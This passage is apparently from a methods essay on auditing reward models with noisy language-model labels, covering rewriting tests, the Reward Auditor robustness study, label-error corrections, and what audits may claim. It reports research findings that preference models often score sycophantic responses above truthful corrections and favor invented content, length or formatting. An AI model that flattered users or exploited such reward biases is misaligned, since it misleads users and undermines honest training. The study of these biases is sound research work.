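He and colleagues provide some evidence that the quality of an edit depends on whether it adds or removes a behavior. They had GPT-5-mini add or remove behaviors in 50 pairs of responses, and had two models rate the edits from 1 to 10. With a simple instruction, additions averaged 9.4 from both judges, while removals averaged 8.0 from one and 8.4 from the other. The ratings reflect both whether the edit worked and whether it changed anything else, so they don't show which caused the difference. When the rewriter was first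 given the exact words that expressed the behavior, removals rose to 9.3 and 9.2. However, one of the judges was GPT-5-mini, rating its own edits.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score did not change. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as typos became more frequent, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly wrong.

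In the second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and used length as the attribute. They selected reviews so that length became increasingly associated with positive sentiment. The naive estimate of length's effect changed a lot, but RATE's stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero, though it drifted downward.

These tests show that RATE can remove side effects, but they can't detect failed edits, because when the true effect is zero, a rewriter that never changed the attribute would also give the right answer. A third test used helpfulness, which should have a positive effect, and RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant as helpfulness became more strongly correlated with complexity. But nobody knew the true size of that effect, so an estimate that was always a third too small would also have passed.

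### Results on real reward models

On publicly available reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias toward long answers may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. The company NCSOFT built one of the models partly to reduce another's length bias, and by RATE's estimate the improvement was smaller than it first appeared.

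The gap could also have other causes. Failed edits would shrink RATE's estimates, and small edits could too. Naturally long and short answers may differ by hundreds of words, while a rewriter asked for a longer answer may add only a sentence. An auditor can check the size of the edits by counting the words in both versions.

Other studies still find a length bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewriting and found that models preferred the longer version about 60% of the time. *One Bias After Another* found that length bias persists in high-quality reward models. The bias may well be smaller than naive comparisons suggest, but it is probably not just an artifact.

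### Reward Auditor

Edits can also test whether a reward model's preferences are stable. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of edit on pairs of responses with a known better answer. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five changed the responses, for example by adding Markdown formatting, replacing words with synonyms or translating the text.

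For each pair, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in the better response before and after the edit. To test whether the average drop could be due to chance, they randomly reversed the signs of the individual changes many times and counted how often the resulting average drop was at least as large as the real one. They also adjusted for the number of tests.

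Of 26 reward models, 21 did not stay reliable across both kinds of edit on chat responses. Edits to the responses generally did more damage than edits to the prompts, and confidence fell for nearly all the models after synonym replacement or translation. The models' preferences were more stable for math and code.

Zang and colleagues say that these two edits "alter the semantic core of the response". If so, a drop in confidence may be justified, because a clumsy synonym can make a good answer worse. Translating a response into another language and back would help separate the effect of language from the damage that translation does, much as RATE does with rewrites.

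Reward Auditor also measures something different from RATE. If translation lowered both responses' scores by one point, the model's confidence would not change, although the effect on each score would be large.

Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train language models, once on ordinary data and once on data with similar edits. The more vulnerable the reward model was, the worse the language model trained on edited data did against the one trained on ordinary data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The test therefore seems to predict practical problems. But GPT-5 judged the results, and the researchers chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would across all 26.

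### When a labeler measures the edit

Revel and colleagues combined edits with automatic labels. They had the small model Mistral 7B reword a random 1% of the pairs in hh-rlhf without changing their meaning. A language model then labeled the new versions for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment. They focused on responses whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed.

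The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs before rewriting and 71% after. This drop may not come from any of the five features. The reward model had trained on the original pairs, so it may have done better on wording it had already seen.

Revel and colleagues then tested which label changes predicted new disagreements with people. Only changes in sentiment were significant predictors. The odds of a new disagreement were 1.13 times as high when the preferred response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected one became more positive.

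After a response is rewritten, its label can change because the feature changed or because the labeler made a mistake on one version. Suppose rewriting changes a feature in 50 of 1,000 responses, and the labeler from the running example makes independent errors on the two versions. It would detect about 36 of the real changes, but its label would also change on about 211 responses where the feature stayed the same, so only about one label change in seven would be real. Errors on two similar texts are probably not independent, so the share of real changes should be higher, but many label changes could still be false.

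The lack of significant results for the other features is therefore weak evidence that the reward model ignores them. The sentiment result is also uncertain, because labelers disagreed a lot about sentiment. People could check it by comparing the original and rewritten responses.

### Which questions can editing answer?

Editing is better than regression for finding out whether a reward model responds to a specific change. To test the honesty penalty that Revel and colleagues reported, for example, an auditor could change one fact in each honest answer to a false one, keep the length and tone the same, and check whether the score rises. If the negative coefficient came from length or a halo effect, the score should stay the same or fall. People would need to confirm that the new statements are false.

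Helpfulness is harder to isolate because adding useful information also makes an answer longer. The instructions to the rewriter effectively define what counts as helpfulness. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" response may produce different edits from asking for one with additional relevant information.

Edited responses may also differ from natural ones. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, people preferred lists and headings more strongly in edited pairs than in natural ones, and jargon less strongly. One explanation they offer is that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses. Reward models may also react differently to edited text.

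An auditor can test only the edits that someone thinks of, though language models can suggest more. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases, and found that one leading reward model often favored redundant spacing and invented content. In a separate study, He et al. had GPT-4o explain why one response scored higher than another, then tested its explanations by editing. Only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests, which required that adding the behavior raise the score and removing it lower the score. Some explanations may have failed because the edits were faulty, but the results show that plausible explanations need testing.

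Editing responses measures how much a feature changes the reward model's score, but how much that feature contributes to the variation in scores in practice also depends on how common it is. If features are uncorrelated, each accounts for a variance in scores of effect² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence). Flattery, with an effect of 1.0 and a prevalence of 30%, accounts for 0.21, while a feature with an effect of 3.0 and a prevalence of 1% accounts for only 0.09. To estimate prevalence, the auditor still needs labels and has to correct for their errors.

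## What may an audit with noisy labels claim about a reward model?

Some claims about a reward model tolerate labeling errors much better than others. Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers who can't collect checked labels and model the errors not to use a language model's labels at all. That is good advice for claims about the size of an effect, but too strict for some of the others:

| Claim | When the naive coefficients are enough | What the auditor needs otherwise |
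|---|---|---|
| The feature affects the score, in a given direction | Errors are nondifferential, the labeler is better than guessing, and the other features are measured well or unrelated to this one | A corrected coefficient, or an edit |
| The effect is about 1.0 point | The labels are nearly perfect | A corrected coefficient |
| The feature matters more than another | The gap is too large for differences in shrinkage to explain | Corrected coefficients for both features |
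| The feature does not matter | Errors are nondifferential, the other features are measured well, and the interval is narrow even after allowing for shrinkage | A corrected coefficient with a narrow interval |
| The feature matters "controlling for" another | Errors in the feature's own label are nondifferential, and the control is measured exactly | Checked labels for the control too |
| Training changed the feature's weight, or two reward models weight it differently | Both models scored the same labeled responses, errors are nondifferential, and there is only one feature | Corrected coefficients for the difference in scores |

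Labeling errors can shrink a feature's estimated effect, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that the feature does not matter. Before training on hh-rlhf, the reward model studied by Revel and colleagues had a coefficient of −0.02 for discriminatory responses, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.04. If labeling errors shrank the estimate to 31% of the true effect, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the true effect could be a penalty of up to 0.27. GPT-4-turbo labeled only about 2% of responses discriminatory, so the shrinkage could well be greater.

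An audit can most safely claim to have "controlled for" a feature when a program measures that feature. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,038 votes between pairs of data analyses written by language models. They took nine features, such as running time and the number of figures, from logs and the finished reports, so no labeler had to judge them. They tested each feature separately and then all nine together. Longer running times and more figures and tables raised the odds of winning in both cases. If a labeler had judged the features, a large change in a coefficient between the two regressions would be a sign that it depends on the other features' labels.

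Even an exact control can remove too much. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, gave a small public reward model correct and buggy solutions to programming problems. The model scored the correct solution higher 61.5% of the time when comments were added only to that solution, but 50.7% when they were added only to the buggy one. Subtracting the part of the score that surface features predict cut this gap from 10.8 points to 3.7. On datasets without such edits, the subtraction sometimes improved the score on examples where surface features were misleading, but whenever it did, it made the score less accurate overall. The part it removed may have contained information about quality. Controlling for length may similarly remove some of what makes an answer helpful.

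### Comparing two reward models

The mixture matrix M, which *mecor* (2021) calls the calibration model matrix, turns true coefficients into naive ones. It is the same for two reward models if the auditor uses the same responses and labels for both. If the errors are also nondifferential for both models, then in a large sample

naive coefficients of A − naive coefficients of B = M × (true coefficients of A − true coefficients of B)

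If each listed feature has the same weight in both models, the right side is zero and the naive coefficients agree. The converse also holds if M is invertible, which it normally is unless some label carries no information of its own. Labeling errors therefore don't invalidate a joint finding of no difference. But the finding covers only the listed features, and the auditor must allow for shrinkage when stating how large a difference the data rule out.

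With a single feature, label noise also leaves the ratio of the two models' coefficients unchanged. If one model adds 1.0 point for flattery and the other adds 0.5, the labels from the running example give estimates of 0.69 and 0.34, so the first model still appears to reward flattery twice as much.

With several features, the difference for any one of them can be wrong. Take the earlier example in which the quality label was noisy and the flattery label was exact, and suppose that model B rewards quality twice as much as model A:

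| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of quality | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| True effect of flattery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive coefficient of quality | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Naive coefficient of flattery | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

An auditor would wrongly conclude that B rewards flattery more than A does. An auditor could also miss a real difference. If B penalized flattery by 0.24 points, its naive flattery coefficient would be 0.24, the same as A's. The quality coefficients would still differ, so a finding of no difference has to cover the whole list.

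The easiest way to compare the two models is to subtract one model's score from the other's for each response and regress the difference on the labels. This gives the differences between the models' coefficients, with correct standard errors, and allows a single test of whether they are all zero. It also needs a weaker assumption, because the labeling errors only have to be unrelated to the difference in scores. If both models reward length equally, length cancels out of the difference, even if the labeler makes more mistakes on long responses.

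The scores must be on a common scale, because a model whose scores are twice as spread out would seem to weight every feature twice as heavily. One solution is to divide each model's scores by the standard deviation of its within-pair score differences. Coefficients from two separate audits are harder to compare, since different responses or a different labeler would change M.

### Did training teach the model to reward harmlessness?

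In the audit by Revel and colleagues, training on hh-rlhf raised the reward model's harmlessness coefficient by 2.94 points, from −0.85 to 2.09. A different M can't explain the change, because the responses and their labels were the same before and after training. A different scale can't explain it either, because the scores covered similar ranges (−6.9 to 7.1 before training and −8.5 to 6.2 after).

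Errors related to the reward are also an unlikely explanation. Suppose 40% of the "harmful" labels were wrong and training did not change the reward for harmlessness. To produce a change of 2.94, training would need to lower the scores of the mislabeled responses by 2.94/0.40, or about 7.3 points, relative to similar responses, which is half of the model's whole range. In contrast, a gap of only 0.43 points would explain the honesty penalty.

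Several related coefficients moved in the same direction:

| Feature | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | +2.94 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 | +0.73 |
| Insulting | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.20 | −0.62 | −0.82 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | −1.60 |

The broad conclusion that training made the model favor safer responses therefore holds without correction for label errors. It is less certain how much of the change is due to harmlessness itself, because these features overlap. A response that violates someone's privacy is also harmful, so if GPT-4-turbo missed some privacy violations, part of their effect would be attributed to harmlessness. The exact figure of 2.94 can't be confirmed without checked labels.

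Labeling errors could explain why the earlier version appeared to penalize harmlessness. With 40% of the "harmful" labels wrong, the mislabeled responses would have needed to score only about 2.1 points higher than similar ones to explain the coefficient of −0.85. This is possible because the earlier version already gave 1.4 points for eloquence alone, and detailed answers to dangerous-sounding questions may have been both well written and wrongly labeled harmful.

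Mistakes that the reward model shares with GPT-4-turbo could also have inflated the change. When the two versions of the reward model preferred different responses, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the later version about 69% of the time (assuming it was undecided equally often whichever version agreed with people). We would expect this if training taught the model to recognize harm and help, but also if it taught the model to match GPT-4-turbo's judgments of them, including the mistaken ones.

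Readers could test this with fairly few pairs. Confirming the honesty penalty would take about 5,000, but by the same calculation, about 300 would be enough to detect a change in harmlessness half as large as the one reported.

### Which features matter most?

Revel and colleagues list harmlessness, preserving privacy, helpfulness, eloquence and sentiment as the top features driving rewards. The order of this list is much less certain than the change in harmlessness.

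Ranking the features by coefficient would be a problem even if every label were correct. The coefficients for privacy and helpfulness differ by only 0.02, less than one standard error. Sentiment is labeled negative, neutral or positive, so its coefficient of 0.77 is the effect of one step. Moving two steps, from negative to positive, adds 1.53 points, which would rank sentiment second.

"Driving rewards" could also refer to how much a feature contributes to the variation in scores. Using the naive coefficients and treating the features as uncorrelated gives a different order:

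| Feature | Size of coefficient | Share of responses labeled as having it | Variance in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2.09 | 92% | 0.33 |
| Breaks privacy | 1.10 | 0.9% | 0.01 |
| Helpful | 1.08 | 74% | 0.22 |
| Eloquent | 0.81 | 30% | 0.14 |

Labeling errors make the order even less certain. If GPT-4-turbo caught 80% of privacy violations and wrongly flagged one in 200 other responses, the true penalty would be about 2.5 points, more than the measured effect of harmlessness. Correcting the harmlessness labels could reverse the order again.

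### Do raters favor responses that match the user's views?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences is one of the most predictive features of human choices. This conclusion needs no correction for labeling error if it is read as a claim about GPT-4's labels, but showing that raters reward agreement for its own sake requires more evidence.

One difficulty is that a response could get this label simply by doing what the user wanted. The feature combines two questions put to GPT-4, one about agreement with what the user stated and one about agreement with what the user implied. For the second, GPT-4 was asked which response "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs implied by the human". Someone who asks for a quick recipe implies a preference for a quick recipe.

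Adding the two effects makes sense because GPT-4 could easily confuse the questions, which would move some of the effect from one to the other but leave the sum about the same. However, adding them also gives agreement an advantage in the ranking, because the other features have only one effect each.

Noise in the other labels could also contribute. True statements deserve agreement, so some of the effect of truthfulness may be attributed to agreement. Suppose the truthfulness label has a reliability of 0.5 and the two features correlate at 0.3. Agreement's estimated weight would then rise by about 0.16 for each point of truthfulness's true weight. The largest effect in the study corresponds to a weight of 0.24, so truthfulness would need a weight of about 1.5 to explain all of it. A weight that large is implausible for a single feature, but smaller contributions from several features, such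 as relevance and informativeness, could add up.

Labeling errors that depend on which response people chose are a greater danger because the effect is small. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) shows that the true odds ratio is at least the observed one divided by the strength of the differential error. An effect of 6 percentage points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6 between pairs labeled in opposite directions. GPT-4 could produce this ratio without any true effect if, among pairs with the same true difference in agreement, it labeled the response people preferred as the more agreeable one 56% of the time instead of 50%, which a mild halo effect might cause.

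Sharma and colleagues tested their ranking by refitting the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and by leaving out individual features. Agreement always stayed near the top, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. These tests address sampling error and missing features, but not labeling errors, because every refit used the same labels.

The paper's better evidence for sycophancy comes from a separate experiment. Sharma and colleagues wrote or generated responses to 266 misconceptions, so they knew which responses were meant to agree with the user's mistake. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic response, which was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model. The sycophantic response usually scored below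 corrections that explained the mistake, but it scored above them 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. This supports the claim that the model sometimes scores sycophantic responses above truthful ones, and it doesn't depend on a regression on noisy labels.

The audit does not show how much agreement matters in ordinary conversations. To find out, people would have to check the labels for agreement, for the features most closely related to it, and for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that whether the claim deserved agreement makes a difference.

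### The case for leaving labels uncorrected

There is good evidence that current labelers match careful people, and many researchers would conclude that there is little to correct. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. On the seven clearer tasks, agreement among the three researchers averaged 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the models except the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the figures were 0.28 for the researchers and 0.29 to 0.44 for the same models.

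The same seems to hold for the features in audits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a model's ratings of flattery and agreement in 160 conversations matched people's ratings at least as well as people's ratings matched each other.

But a labeler that matches people still makes many errors when people disagree this much. If errors in yes-or-no labels are independent, and false alarms and misses are about equally common, a naive coefficient shrinks to roughly its true value times the square root of the agreement between two equally good labelers. Agreement of 0.61 would shrink a true effect of 1.0 to 0.78, and agreement of 0.28 would shrink it to 0.53. Comparing responses within pairs would usually shrink it further. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that in social science, conclusions based on labels from state-of-the-art models were wrong for about a third of the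 hypotheses tested.

Nakamura and colleagues would object to calling all of this error. They found that models and people tend to disagree on the same texts, which they attribute to ambiguity in the texts and the instructions. This is a reason to write better definitions. When they clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. A true effect of 1.0 would then come out as 0.80 instead of 0.52, by the square-root approximation. Revel and colleagues could have defined their vaguer features more clearly before collecting six million labels.

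If some responses remain ambiguous, the auditor can calculate the coefficient twice, first counting them all as flattering and then counting none of them. Suppose 250 responses clearly flatter and score 1.0 on average, 650 clearly don't and average 0, and 100 are ambiguous and average 0.5. The coefficient is 0.86 in the first calculation and 0.93 in the second, so the ambiguity hardly matters here.

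Responses that confuse both people and labelers may also mislead the reward model, so high agreement doesn't rule out errors related to the reward.

Another defense is that the auditor wants to study the labeler's own concept of the feature. Revel and colleagues say that their labels approximate how a language model trained on the reward may "perceive" the features. On this view, GPT-4-turbo's harmlessness labels can't be systematically wrong, because its own concept of harmlessness defines the feature.

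This position is consistent and removes the need for human labels. But it limits the audit to claiming that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that GPT-4-turbo labels harmless, which is less interesting than claiming that it rewards harmlessness. The narrower claim may also hold for only one labeler. Given how much labelers disagreed about eloquence, a language model trained on the reward might not share GPT-4-turbo's concept of harmlessness either. Anyone who wants to know whether a reward model encourages actual harm still needs labels that track harm.

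Finally, an auditor may care only about prediction. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature from preference data even if the feature doesn't cause people's choices. They used their uncorrected features to find LMArena votes against refusals and relabeled the harmful examples. This improved safety on a standard benchmark by 37% without lowering overall performance.

They did not need correct coefficients for this purpose, because they could test the result directly. But predictions become unreliable when someone changes the responses, for example by training a language model on the reward. In the earlier example where the reward depended only on quality, a developer relying on the naive flattery coefficient would expect more flattery to raise the score, but adding flattery would not change it.

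### What to report

Readers of an audit need to know how much labeling error its claims can withstand. *RAW* (2026), which studies whether people return to a chatbot after it refuses a request, is a good example. For its seven significant results, 24% to 51% of the conversations labeled as refusals would have to be mislabeled, in the most damaging way, to reverse the sign. That is 2.1 to 7.6 times the rate at which a second labeler disagreed. Human checks would give a better comparison than a second labeler.

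Auditors can also add errors to their labels and check which findings still hold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) randomly changed about a third of its labels, and its rankings of language models stayed almost the same. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) adds the kinds of mistakes found in its labeler's output, which is more realistic. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) considers the worst case. If up to 5% of the labels in each period were wrong, four of its larger trends would still hold, but some smaller ones could reverse.

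An audit report should include:

- The definition of each feature, with rules for borderline cases.
- The labeler's exact version, settings and prompt. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that choosing a model also means choosing its pattern of errors.
- Sensitivity and specificity in each stratum, such as short and long responses, with the number of responses checked and how often the readers agreed.
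- The relation between errors and the reward. For each feature, this means comparing the average scores of missed and caught cases, and of false alarms and correctly unflagged responses.
- Naive and corrected coefficients side by side, with intervals that include the uncertainty from the checked subsample. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two free packages for such corrections, ppi_py and dsl.
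- The amount of error that would overturn each main claim, next to the amount that readers found.
- Any claim that the evidence was too weak to support. Weon and Kang make such refusals a standard outcome of their reporting procedure.
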